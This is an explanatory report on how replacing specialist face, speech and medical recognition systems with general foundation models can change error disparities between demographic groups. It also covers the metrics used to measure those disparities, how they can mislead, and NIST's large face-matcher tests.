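# Error Disparities Between Population Groups When General AI Models Replace Specialist Recognition Systems

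## What changes when a general model replaces a specialist recognition system

A recognition system is software that takes an image or a recording and returns a label, an identity or a transcript. Border agencies use such systems to match travellers to passport photographs, call centres use them to transcribe calls, and hospitals use them to flag scans that may show disease. Until recently, developers mostly built specialists, systems designed for one job with data collected for that job. Organisations increasingly use generalists for the same jobs. These models, usually called foundation models, are trained on broad data and applied to many tasks. The best-known generalists for pictures are vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. Domain foundation models fall between specialists and generalists because their pretraining is broad but limited to one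 field, such as chest X-rays.

Specialist systems and general models both make more errors for some groups of people than for others, a difference researchers call a disparity. Switching to a general model can lower the average error but raise the error for one group, so we can't infer from better average accuracy that disparities have shrunk.

### Face matching done two ways

*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) describes the three steps that a standard specialist system uses to match faces. First, a neural network turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. Its developers have trained it on large collections of faces labelled by identity, so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. Second, the system computes how similar two embeddings are. Third, it accepts the two photographs as the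 same person if their similarity is above a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and raising it lets fewer impostors through but turns away more genuine users.

A vision-language model needs none of this machinery. Öztürk and colleagues gave each of nine openly available models two photographs and a short instruction asking for a number from 0 to 100 for how likely it was that both showed the same person. They rescaled the answer to between 0 and 1 and used it as a similarity score. Eight of the nine models had no special training on faces, and none received examples of the matching task. This is zero-shot use, which means applying a model to a task without training it on labelled examples of that task.

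Both systems apply a threshold to a score to reach a decision, but a prompted general model needs much more computation. A specialist computes one embedding per photograph and stores it, so comparing ten photographs of one person with ten of another takes twenty runs of the network. The prompted model has to run once for every pair, or a hundred times. Öztürk and colleagues therefore cut one standard benchmark down to 10,000 comparisons, and each model still needed about 20 days on a high-end graphics processor. The smaller test makes disparities harder to measure. It had 5,000 comparisons within the white group but only 670 within the African group, too few to measure an error that happens once in a thousand.

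The two types of system also use different parts of the picture. Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) found in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* that face specialists do best on tightly cropped faces, whereas most of the general models they tested with different crops did better when the picture also included ears, hair and shoulders.

### Three forms of replacement

*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of language-based models that take over from specialised ones, distinguishes eight senses of "replacement". For example, a general model may match a specialist's accuracy but not its robustness, or it may merely call the specialist as a tool. Three forms of replacement matter for recognition products, and they differ in how much task-specific training remains after the switch.

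Zero-shot prompting keeps none of it. Besides the face-matching prompt, the classic example is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) explains that training pulls an image's embedding towards the embedding of its own text and pushes it away from those of other images' texts. The user can then classify a new picture without collecting labelled examples. They write down the candidate labels, and CLIP turns the picture and each label into embeddings and picks the label whose embedding is nearest to the picture's.

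A second form of replacement still uses some labelled data. The developer leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small classifier on the embeddings it produces (frozen features). Google's *CXR Foundation Model* documentation recommends this for chest X-rays, where a hospital with a small amount of labelled data can train classifiers for fractures or misplaced tubes, all using the same embedding of each X-ray. For medical images generally, Microsoft says training a classifier typically takes under a minute on an ordinary processor. But a small classifier can only use what the embedding contains. If pretraining discarded the visual details that reveal a disease in one group of patients, training on local labels will not recover them.

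In the third form, the provider rebuilds the product on a broadly pretrained model, often with a great deal of labelled data. The customer keeps using what looks like the same service.

### Replacements on record

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rebuilt its transcription service around a foundation model in November 2023. According to *Amazon Transcribe announces a new speech foundation model-powered ASR system* (ASR is automatic speech recognition), the model has several billion parameters and was trained on millions of hours of unlabelled audio in more than 100 languages. Batch-processing customers got it without changing their code. AWS reported accuracy improvements of 20% to 50% in most languages, and of 30% to 70% on telephone speech. These figures are averages over all speakers of a language, and the announcement does not break them down by accent, age or sex. In its service card for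 Transcribe, AWS advises customers to measure effectiveness on their own audio, because different systems may respond differently to the same recording. This is sound advice, but customers whose code still works after the change have little to prompt them to run such a test.

The medical case is better documented. Aidoc, an Israeli company, sells software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's reading list. It announced a new version of its rib fracture tool, built on its foundation model, CARE1, and claimed that a vast and diverse dataset could make the model generalise better. Aidoc's *510(k) Summary* (2024), filed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the old and new versions as identical in most aspects apart from the training process and performance. Developers still trained the new version on images labelled for the finding. In a test on 308 CT scans from five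 American sites, the software flagged 95.2% of the scans that showed three or more acute fractures.

The summary lists the patients' age and sex but gives no error rates by either. The test had 104 positive scans, 36 from women, 61 from men and 7 from patients of unrecorded sex. The software detected 95.2% of them, so it missed five. The published totals don't rule out that all five were women's scans, which would mean it missed 14% of women with fractures and no men, or that all five were men's, which would mean it missed 8% of men and no women. The FDA (2026) has since cleared a single Aidoc product that covers eleven findings in the chest, abdomen and pelvis, with modules fine-tuned from one foundation model. The summary for that product also gives patients' age and sex for each finding but no accuracy by group.

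Microsoft is only partly replacing its specialist services with general models. It will shut down its Image Analysis service on 25 September 2028 and directs customers to several successors, including the GPT models and, for zero-shot classification, SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. For face tasks, it directs them to its specialist Face service. On the same date, Microsoft will end support for Custom Vision, which customers used to train small classifiers on their own pictures. About 50 images per label were a good start, according to Microsoft's *What is Custom Vision?*. The suggested alternatives are conventional automated training on another Microsoft platform or a generative model steered by prompts. A customer who chooses the generative model may lose the only part of the system that was trained on data from its own population.

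### Which way each change could push the gap

Replacing a specialist recognition system with a general model changes the training data, the learning objective, the set of possible answers, the role of language, and the threshold. Each change gives reasonable grounds for predicting that disparities should narrow, and also for predicting that they should widen. Only tests on people can decide between these predictions.

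The argument for broader training data is that it covers more kinds of people. A specialist model learns from the places where its developer could obtain labels, which may be a handful of hospitals. Google Research's *Helping everyone build AI for healthcare applications with open foundation models* contains the standard warning that models built without sufficiently diverse patients, devices and protocols may fail when the setting changes. AWS sampled its audio to balance languages, with the stated aim of high accuracy in under-represented ones, though this does not guarantee balance between the accents or age groups within a language. But Ali and colleagues point out that builders of foundation models take most of their data from the internet and have put quantity before quality. More data with the same skew does not change the proportion of each group. Ali and colleagues also say that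 a fault in a general model can spread much further than a fault in a model for one task. In a product like Aidoc's, a weakness of the shared model on one group of patients could in principle affect all eleven findings.

A specialist model that a hospital has tuned on its own patients may serve them well for that reason alone, and the hospital loses this benefit if it switches to an untuned generalist. Even if it tunes the new model, what worked for the old one may not suit it. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) tuned two models to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays: EVA-X, a domain foundation model for chest X-rays, and DINOv3, a generalist. They tuned each model once only on patients under 60 and once only on patients aged 60 and over. Raising the number of positive training examples from 100 to 500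 shifted the advantage towards training on younger patients for EVA-X, and towards training on older patients for DINOv3. In a second task, on photographs of the retina, the advantage shifted towards training on older patients for both the domain model and the generalist. The main results measure accuracy over all test patients together, so they do not show whether a gap between age groups opened or closed, and the error margins exclude variation between training runs. Still, the chest X-ray result gives a hospital reason to reconsider which data it tunes on after switching models.

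The learning objective, meaning what training rewards, can also change. A specialist diagnostic model learns to reproduce labels, so if doctors have missed a disease more often in one group, the model learns to miss it too. Self-supervised training, in which the model learns from the structure of unlabelled recordings or images, does not depend on such labels. This favours generalists, but less than it first appears, because biased labels can return when someone trains a classifier on frozen features or fine-tunes the whole model, as Aidoc did. Objectives built on captions may instead put generalists at a disadvantage. A specialist face recognition model has to separate people who look alike, but training on captions does not require this. Two women of similar age and colouring may well have nearly the same caption, and a model could satisfy its objective by representing their images similarly.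 This would probably lead to false matches between people of the same group, and more of them in groups that captions describe in less detail.

The user of a general model defines the possible answers in words. This could help people whom a specialist system left out, since a clinic can add a missing skin condition to the list of labels in a minute, or allow the answer "uncertain". It also creates new sources of error. Labels are commonly in English, and an English word for a household object may fit the version found in American homes better than the one found elsewhere. Users can ask for categories that no specialist system was ever built to return; Ali and colleagues give the example of picking out hard workers from résumé photographs. They also worry that zero-shot use leaves developers without the labelled data that would otherwise have let them notice a problem. The wording of a prompt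 can greatly affect accuracy too. Sony and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on the same 200 pairs of faces with two different prompts. When the prompt included a specialist system's verdict and asked for an explanation of it, 116 responses were correct. When the prompt simply asked whether the two faces belonged to the same person, all 200 were correct. The test did not separate the pairs by group, so it does not show whether a poorly worded prompt causes more errors for some groups than for others.

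In speech recognition, the switch to a general model also changes the language prior, which is a model's built-in expectation about which words tend to follow which. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) sorts current systems into three designs. The oldest turns sound into letters without a language model. The second, which includes OpenAI's Whisper, learns a prior from its training transcripts. The newest feeds the sound into a large language model that has already learned from vast amounts of text. A strong prior can recover a word blurred by noise or an unfamiliar accent, which should most help the speakers whose words the system would otherwise lose. But the text behind the prior is mostly standard English, so when a speaker's dialect leaves out a verb that standard grammar requires, the system may add the verb to the transcript even though the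 speaker didn't say it.

The threshold gets the least attention of the five and may be the easiest to get wrong. Scores from two models are not equivalent, so a cut-off tuned for the old system is not valid for the new one. Whoever resets it can check each group's errors before choosing a value. Aidoc's new version, for example, has four operating points besides the default, where its predecessor had two. At one of them it catches 98.1% of positive scans and correctly leaves 90.2% of negative ones unflagged; at another the figures are 88.5% and 95.1%. However, Aidoc chose these points using figures for all patients together, and a point that is acceptable overall can still be a poor one for a particular group.

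A more basic difficulty with prompted models is that their scores may be too coarse to tune. One of the nine models that Öztürk and colleagues tested returned only two distinct values, and they dropped it from the analysis. Only four produced scores fine enough to set a threshold that accepts one impostor pair in a thousand. Some models also failed to return a valid number for many pairs, and usable scores ranged from 7,200 to 9,990 out of 10,000 comparisons. If such failures affect one group more often, an error rate computed over valid answers will not reflect that disparity. An unannounced upgrade carries a similar risk. Transcribe attaches a confidence score to each word, and a customer who sends low-confidence passages to a human checker may keep using the old cut-off after the underlying model has changed.

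Existing studies often supply only half the evidence needed to test these predictions. Sony and colleagues ran specialists and generalists on the same face pairs but reported only overall accuracy. Öztürk and colleagues reported errors by ethnicity and sex, but only for vision-language models, with no embedding-based matcher run on the same pairs. In a direct test, the tester runs the old and new systems on the same photographs, recordings or scans of the same people and sets both thresholds by the same rule, for instance so that each system wrongly accepts one impostor pair in a thousand overall. The tester then counts each system's errors for each subgroup and compares the gaps between subgroups under the old system with those under the new one.

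## How differences between groups are measured, and how the measures mislead

To compare disparities before and after a switch, a tester has to choose which error to count and how to combine several groups' error rates into one number. Either choice can change whether the disparity appears to grow or shrink. For example, a switch can reduce the difference between two groups' error rates while increasing the ratio between them. A system that fails for everyone can also show no disparity.

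### The errors for each task

A face matcher can make two kinds of mistake, each with its own rate:

False match rate (FMR) = accepted pairs of different people ÷ all pairs of different people

False non-match rate (FNMR) = rejected pairs of the same person ÷ all pairs of the same person

At a border gate, a false match lets an impostor through, and a false non-match sends a genuine traveller to a manual check. Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so researchers often report the equal error rate (EER), the value at which the two rates are equal. The EER is a convenient measure of overall accuracy, but in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) note that operators almost always choose a threshold at which false matches are far rarer than false non-matches. In *A Comparison of Differential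 Performance Metrics*, Chouchane, Busch and colleagues (2024) tested systems that recognise people by voice and considered the EER unsuitable for judging fairness for much the same reason.

For transcription, the usual measure is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words the person spoke. Because inserted words count, a system that invents text can have a WER above 100%. A group's WER also depends on how it is averaged. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) recommends averaging over each speaker's recordings first and then over the speakers in a group. Suppose one of ten speakers supplied 200 recordings with a WER of 30%, and the other nine supplied 20 each with a WER of 5%. Averaging over recordings gives the group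 a WER of 18%, and averaging over speakers gives 7.5%.

Age estimation has no right or wrong answer to count, so testers use the mean absolute error, the average distance in years between estimated and true age:

MAE = Σ |estimated age − true age| ÷ number of people

Mean absolute error (MAE) ignores whether an age estimate is too high or too low. A system that adds three years to every teenager's age has the same MAE as one that subtracts three, but only the first would let minors pass an age check for alcohol.

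In medicine, the false-positive rate is the share of people without a disease whom the system flags, and the underdiagnosis rate is the share of people with a disease whom it reports as clear:

False-positive rate = flagged people without the disease ÷ all people without the disease

Underdiagnosis rate = people with the disease reported as clear ÷ all people with the disease

Some X-ray classifiers have a separate "no finding" label. A sick patient who receives that label is a false positive for "no finding", so the same missed patients can appear as false negatives in one study and false positives in another.

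### Four summaries over groups

Write e₁, e₂, …, eₙ for the error rates of n groups at one shared threshold. Öztürk and colleagues apply four summaries to FMR, and the formulas work for other error rates as well:

Gap = max(e) − min(e)

Max/min ratio = max(e) ÷ min(e)

Maximum over geometric mean = max(e) ÷ (e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ)^(1/n)

Gini coefficient = Σᵢ Σⱼ |eᵢ − eⱼ| ÷ (2n × Σᵢ eᵢ)

When all groups have the same error rate, the gap and the Gini coefficient are 0 and the two ratios are 1. The gap and the max/min ratio use only the worst and best groups. Dividing by the geometric mean instead of the minimum takes every group into account, so a single group with an unusually low error rate affects the result less. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, adds up the differences between all pairs of groups and rises as errors concentrate in one group.

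The maximum Gini coefficient for n groups is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.75 for four. Howard and colleagues multiply the coefficient by n/(n − 1) so that its maximum is 1, but Öztürk and colleagues do not. At a threshold that accepts one impostor pair in a thousand, Öztürk and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.75 across four ethnic groups for two of their general models. This is the maximum for four groups, so all the false matches between people of the same ethnicity fell in a single group. A reader who assumed the maximum was 1 would wrongly conclude that the concentration was serious but incomplete.

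### What ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024 asks for

ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024 is the international standard for measuring how the performance of biometric systems differs between demographic groups. It applies only to systems that recognise who a person is, so it does not cover age estimation, transcription or diagnosis (ISO, 2024). Before the test, the tester must write a plan that names the groups, the error measures and the size of difference that matters, and explains how the tester will collect group labels, control other factors and choose the sample size.

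For two groups, ISO/IEC 19795-10 offers both a difference and a ratio. If the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 10% for one group and 20% for another, the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 2. For more than two groups, the standard adds the Gini coefficient and the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the geometric mean across groups. It also covers statistical uncertainty and how the operator manages thresholds. According to Öztürk and colleagues, testers should report differences and ratios for both FNMR and the false match rate (FMR), but the standard prescribes no single fairness score. It leaves regulators and buyers to decide what level of disparity is acceptable. Work on a revision began in January 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*, a page from the German standards body DIN.

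Researchers had proposed several single scores before the standard appeared. Each uses a weight α between 0 and 1 for how much false matches matter relative to false non-matches:

Fairness discrepancy rate = 1 − [α × FMR gap + (1 − α) × FNMR gap]

Inequity rate = (FMR ratio)^α × (FNMR ratio)^(1 − α)

GARBE = α × FMR Gini + (1 − α) × FNMR Gini

Howard and colleagues tested the first two formulas on 126 face recognition algorithms, found both hard to interpret, and proposed GARBE instead. FMR gaps are usually so much smaller than FNMR gaps that the effect of changing α in the fairness discrepancy rate is hard to interpret intuitively. Chouchane and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for voice recognition. Their five systems all scored between 0.82 and 1 on the fairness discrepancy rate, while their GARBE scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.61. But choosing α still requires a judgement about whose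 inconvenience or risk counts for more, and different users can reasonably choose different values.

Scores that also include accuracy are even harder to interpret. *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues, 2025) ranks speech recognisers by 10 × log₁₀(fairness score ÷ word error rate). OpenAI's Whisper-medium comes first with a fairness score of 57, ahead of Whisper-tiny with 65, because its word error rate is a quarter as high. In the fairness score, the best group gets 100 and the worst gets 0, however far apart they are. The score is then lowered for statistically significant differences, but significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the disparity. These problems are a good argument for the standard's decision not to name a winner.

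### A replacement that narrows the gap and widens the ratio

Ginjala and colleagues published enough figures to calculate all four summaries for a possible replacement of Wav2Vec2-large with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. Wav2Vec2-large is a narrowly trained recogniser without a language model, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B is a newer system built around one. They tested both on Fair-Speech, a collection of recordings in which Americans from seven ethnic groups read prompted sentences. Both systems made the most errors for Black speakers and the fewest for white speakers.

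| Measure | Wav2Vec2-large | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst group's WER | 41.6% | 8.45% |
| Best group's WER | 26.3% | 2.79% |
| Gap | 15.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Max/min ratio | 1.58 | 3.03 |
| Maximum over geometric mean | 1.36 | 2.25 |
| Gini coefficient, uncorrected | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Switching to the newer system would cut the gap between Black and white speakers' error rates by almost two-thirds but nearly double the ratio. Black speakers would see about 330 fewer errors per thousand words and white speakers about 235 fewer. But white speakers' errors would fall by a larger proportion, 89% compared with 80% for Black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues report a value of 203.3 for the newer system in a column headed "Gap (%)". This is the ratio minus one, written as a percentage, not the gap in percentage points.

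Whether the ratio between groups rises or falls can depend on whether the tester counts wrong words or right ones. If word accuracy is 100% minus WER, white speakers' accuracy was 1.26 times that of Black speakers under the old system and is 1.06 times under the new one, so the ratio of accuracies fell even though the ratio of errors rose. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) describes the same problem in a study of 43 countries. In Brazil, poor women were more than 20 times as likely as rich women to give birth without skilled help, but rich women were only 1.38 times as likely as poor women to have it. The gap in percentage points avoids this problem because it is the same size either way.

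The gap can also mislead, because it tends to shrink as errors become rare. If two groups of equal size have an average error rate of 5%, the gap between them cannot exceed 10 percentage points. Some of the narrowing in the speech example may therefore be a mathematical result of lower error rates overall. Ratios tend to grow as an outcome becomes rarer, but Houweling and colleagues found exceptions. In Kazakhstan, child mortality was fairly low for their sample, at 48 per 1,000, yet the rate among poorer families was only 1.01 times the rate among richer ones. Ratios don't always widen when errors fall, so a widening ratio is worth investigating.

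### Which summary suits which decision

A call centre or hospital deciding whether to switch should look first at each group's error rate and then at the gap. Multiplying the gap by the worse-served group's number of words or patients gives the extra errors that group bears. On that basis, the speech replacement is an improvement for both Black and white speakers. The ratio of 3 is a poor reason to keep the old system, though it does justify further work on the new one.

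The ratio between two groups' error rates is more useful than the difference when errors are rare and serious. Suppose a police search wrongly matches one innocent person in 100,000 in one group and one in 1,000 in another. The difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but people in the second group are 100 times as likely to be wrongly matched. Developers can also use the ratio to find where the remaining errors are concentrated and decide where to collect more data.

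The maximum over geometric mean and the Gini coefficient are useful to a buyer who has to compare dozens of face matchers across many groups. *FRTE Demographics*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists both for each algorithm, next to the best and worst error rates. *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (Vemury and Howard, 2022) uses a Gini-based score to make a shortlist. It discards any algorithm that another one beats on both accuracy and equality, which cuts 127 candidates to 9. The buyer still needs each group's error rates for the final choice, because a Gini coefficient does not identify the group that fares worst.

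### Equal because everyone fares badly

Wav2Vec2-large has the smallest ratio of error rates between ethnic groups of the nine recognisers that Ginjala and colleagues tested. They call this "low-accuracy parity", meaning that error rates are nearly equal because the system does badly for everyone. High error rates in all groups leave little room for one group's rate to be several times another's. Houweling and colleagues describe low ratios at high overall rates as "a *necessity*, not an accomplishment". Ginjala and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately by blanking out 30% of each Fair-Speech recording. The ratio between ethnic groups fell for all nine systems, to between 36% and 79% of its original value.

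Face matchers can have similar error rates across groups and still be inaccurate for all of them. On a test set balanced across four ethnic groups, Öztürk and colleagues found the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.02, in a general model with an equal error rate (EER) of 49%, barely better than chance. Their most accurate model had an EER of 29% and a Gini coefficient of 0.29. Vemury and Howard point out that, at the extreme, a matcher that accepts every pair of faces is perfectly equal because its false match rate (FMR) is 100% in every group.

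*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) describes the "levelling down" objection that philosophers raise to judging by equality alone. The objection is that a strict egalitarian would prefer everyone to be equally worse off than for people to have different levels of welfare. Similarly, when a weak general model replaces a strong specialist system, it can appear to reduce disparity while making more errors in every group.

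### One threshold for scores that differ

Most matchers apply the same threshold to everyone, but NIST traces differences in false matches to algorithms that give some groups higher similarity scores, perhaps because developers had too few images of those groups. A small shift in scores can greatly increase false matches. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve, and the threshold lies four standard deviations above the average. About 3 pairs in 100,000 will falsely match. If another group's scores run half a standard deviation higher, about 23 in 100,000 will, or seven times as many.

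The scores for genuine pairs may also shift upwards, so the same group can have more false matches and fewer wrongful rejections. If both sets of scores shift by the same amount, the group's EER does not change, provided the tester calculates it at the group's own threshold. Groups with equal EERs can therefore still show a sevenfold difference at the threshold the operator uses.

Chouchane and colleagues tested a voice matcher that used the same threshold for all speakers. German speakers had a false match rate of 0.59% and a false non-match rate of 2.81%, while Indian speakers had rates of 2.31% and 0.09%. The matcher therefore wrongly rejected German speakers more often but left Indian speakers more exposed to impostors. The test included only eight speakers per nationality, so it illustrates the problem but does not establish how either nationality fares in general.

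Moving the threshold alone can also change the gap. In a hypothetical exam in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, lowering the pass mark shrinks the gap between two groups' pass rates from 17 percentage points to 8. An organisation that replaces its matcher and loosens the threshold at the same time could confuse the effects of the two changes. Testing both systems at several thresholds guards against this. Setting a separate threshold for each group could remove the disparity, but the system would then have to know or guess every user's group, and some people would object to treating users differently by group.

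### Ratios when the smallest error nears zero

A ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's becomes unstable when the best group has almost no errors, and it has no finite value when that group has none. At a threshold that accepts one impostor pair in a thousand, this ratio across ethnic groups was infinite for every model that Öztürk and colleagues could assess on one of their benchmarks, although the gaps were only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Chouchane and colleagues could calculate the inequity rate for only one of their five voice systems, because each of the other four had no false matches for at least one group.

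The geometric mean is steadier while all the rates are above zero, but it becomes zero if any one rate is zero. The Gini coefficient can still be calculated as long as at least one group has errors. An infinite ratio is not evidence of infinite unfairness, because a group with no errors in a few hundred comparisons may well have some in the next few thousand. When a group has no errors, it is more informative to report the number of errors and comparisons for each group, with a margin of uncertainty.

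The ratio of the worst group's errors to the best group's can mislead, especially when a replacement model works well. If the new model reduces the best group's errors from five to one and the worst group's from ten to four, the ratio doubles from 2 to 4. One more error in the best group would bring it back to 2.

### Differences that come from the test

Groups in a test can differ in their recordings, vocabulary or illnesses as well as in the attribute under study, a problem statisticians call confounding. NIST gives two examples from photography: poor lighting that underexposes dark skin, and a camera that staff have not adjusted for very tall or short people. Both raise false non-matches. The disparity is real for the travellers the system turns away, but a better camera may do more to fix it than a new model would.

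Speech tests have similar problems. In Fair-Speech, men have about twice the WER of women. Herron and colleagues point out that the men in the collection are far more likely than the women to be African American, and that its creators did not analyse the two attributes together. Some of the difference between Black and white speakers in the worked example could therefore be a difference between men and women. Ginjala and colleagues found that native English speakers had higher error rates than many non-native speakers, which they attribute to the larger share of Black and Native American speakers among the native English speakers.

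Matched designs are the main remedy. The tester makes the groups alike in everything except the attribute of interest, or compares only similar people within each group. NIST calculates false matches only between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, so that easy comparisons, such as an old man with a young woman, do not lower the rate. Fair-Speech gives its speakers the same prompts, so that no group has harder sentences. But matching can also hide differences the tester wants to measure. If a group's everyday grammar differs from standard English, a test on identical sentences will miss any errors that this grammar causes in real conversations.

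When exact matching isn't possible, a statistical model can adjust for the differences. Rai and colleagues use a regression of this form:

log(WER) = β₀ + β₁X + β₂Z + u

X marks the group, Z stands for other measured factors, and e^β₁ is the ratio between groups after adjusting for Z. The term u allows for differences between individual speakers. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021) explains that this term is necessary because recordings from one person share features such as an accent, so they are not independent evidence. No regression can adjust for factors that nobody recorded, but Herron and colleagues suggest a way to check for them. Voices change little during middle age, so a large difference between two middle-aged groups probably means that the sample is unbalanced in some other way.

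For diagnosis, the mix of disease matters most. Suppose a model detects 95% of advanced cases and 60% of early cases in both groups. If 80% of the cases in group A are advanced, the model misses 12% of that group's cases. If only 40% are advanced in group B, it misses 26%. The underdiagnosis gap is 14 points, even though the model is equally accurate for patients at the same stage. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor will generally perform unequally when groups differ in such ways. One exception is when a disease looks the same in every group but is more common in some, because a model that does not use group membership will then have the same underdiagnosis rate in every group, and the same false-positive rate.

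Pfohl and colleagues recommend weighting patients so that the groups have a comparable mix. In the example, giving early and advanced cases equal weight produces an underdiagnosis rate of 22.5% in both groups. This would indicate that the model treats similar patients alike, but group B would still have more missed disease, so a hospital needs both the weighted and unweighted rates. Weighting also cannot correct for a badly selected sample without further assumptions. If a hospital scans only the sickest members of one group, its data may misrepresent how the model would perform on everyone else in that group.

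Running the old and new systems on the same data reduces confounding but doesn't eliminate it. If one group's recordings are noisier, a new model that is more robust to noise will narrow the error gap even if it handles the group's accent no better than the old system did.

### Disputed labels and combined groups

All these calculations depend on the tester knowing which group each person belongs to. Bergen, Kirkby and colleagues (2025), in *Writing about health inequality*, stress that race and ethnicity are social categories whose meaning varies between countries, and that sex and gender are distinct. By their account, US federal standards record Hispanic origin separately from race, whereas Fair-Speech lists Hispanic speakers alongside Black and white ones. It also matters who assigns the labels. Law enforcement officers assigned those in the police photographs behind the error rates that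 Howard and colleagues analysed, and their labels may not match what the people photographed would have said.

The ISO standard advises testers not to infer group membership from the sample under test. A distorted lens that makes a face look wider, for instance, could change both the matcher's score and the group the tester assigns the person to, creating a link between the two. For sex, the standard accepts only self-report or DNA analysis. Broad labels can also conceal differences. Herron and colleagues criticise a speech collection whose "Asian" dialect category combines speakers from South and East Asia.

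Examining one demographic label at a time can hide a disparity, even when the labels are accurate. A system might have an error rate of 10% for Black men and white women, and 2% for Black women and white men. If the four groups are equal in size, the average error rate is 6% for men, for women, for Black people and for white people. The fivefold difference appears only in the combined, or intersectional, groups. Herron and colleagues cite research on Dutch speech in which the gap between the sexes was smallest among children and the gap between age groups was largest among women.

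Combining attributes quickly produces many small groups. NIST's five regions, five age groups and two sexes make 50 combinations. As groups shrink, more of them will have no observed errors, and even one such group makes the max/min ratio infinite. The highest observed rate also tends to rise and the lowest to fall by chance, even if the true rates are equal. The max/min ratio will therefore usually be larger across 50 groups than across seven, so a tester comparing two systems has to use the same groups for both.

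## What large tests of specialist systems found

To show that a general model narrows disparities, researchers need to know how large they were in the specialist system it replaces. The best data are for face matching, because NIST has tested most of the industry's algorithms on government photographs and published the errors by group. Tests of specialist systems for speech, X-rays and household objects are smaller and older, and some of the systems tested are no longer sold.

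### NIST's 2019 test of 189 face matchers

The NIST report *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019; NISTIR 8280) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: police mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers at border crossings. The first three collections mostly meet the standards for official portraits, but the border pictures do not because officers take them quickly and in whatever light there is. NIST ran each algorithm as submitted, without adapting it to the photographs, which is how most customers use a face matcher. The algorithms were prototypes, so some may differ from the products their developers sold.

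The mugshots were labelled by race, but the other collections were labelled only by country of birth. Grother and colleagues therefore used only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable stand-in for ethnicity. One part of the study used just over 195 billion comparisons among 696,288 people. Each algorithm had a single threshold for all of these comparisons, the one that gave a false match rate (FMR) of 0.00003 on mugshots, according to a NIST annex. Many academic studies instead set a separate threshold for each group so that all groups have the same FMR, and then compare only false non-matches. Grother and colleagues object that this hides the differences in false matches that a real system would produce with a single threshold.

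The main result was that FMRs often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, whereas false non-match rates (FNMRs) usually varied by a factor of less than 3. On the application portraits, people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the highest FMRs and Eastern Europeans the lowest. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and the rates were also higher for children and the elderly. On mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Some algorithms developed in China, however, had low FMRs for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces.

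Grother and colleagues declined to average these results over algorithms, comparing that to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. An organisation normally runs one algorithm, so the industry average is a poor guide to how much disparity the organisation would remove or add by switching.

The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, replied that the ratios looked large only in relative terms. It pointed out that, outside Somalia, nearly all comparisons between people from the same or different countries gave FMRs below 1%. That is true and may be reassuring for unlocking a phone, but 1% is more than 300 times the 0.003% rate for which NIST had set the thresholds.

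### Why the two errors have different causes

A false non-match happens when two pictures of one person look too different, usually because one picture is poor or the face has aged. The 2019 results fit this explanation. On mugshots, which police take with equipment standardised to give good pictures of all races, Black people had the lowest false non-match rate. On the border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates than others, especially if they were older. When the algorithms compared two good application portraits, false non-matches were so rare that NIST could hardly measure differences between groups. Grother and colleagues caution that the time between a person's two mugshots may have differed by race, which they had not yet analysed.

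Ageing can produce much larger differences in false non-matches than race or sex. Grother's talk *Face Recognition* (2026) gives results for a February 2024 algorithm from the American company Clearview AI, searching a database of 1.6 million people. When people enrolled in their early teens were searched for ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males. It did best on people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60, and some other companies' algorithms did much better on teenagers. To interpret a claim that false non-matches differ little between groups, a buyer therefore needs to know which groups the tester compared and how old the photographs were.

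Differences in false matches persist even in excellent photographs, because they come from the algorithm's uneven similarity scores. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) attributes them to developers who neither train on diverse faces nor train their algorithms to equalise false matches. The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect, because the 2019 study did not investigate causes and NIST does not know what data each developer used. The best evidence is that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on East Asian faces, assuming that a developer's location is a guide to its training data.

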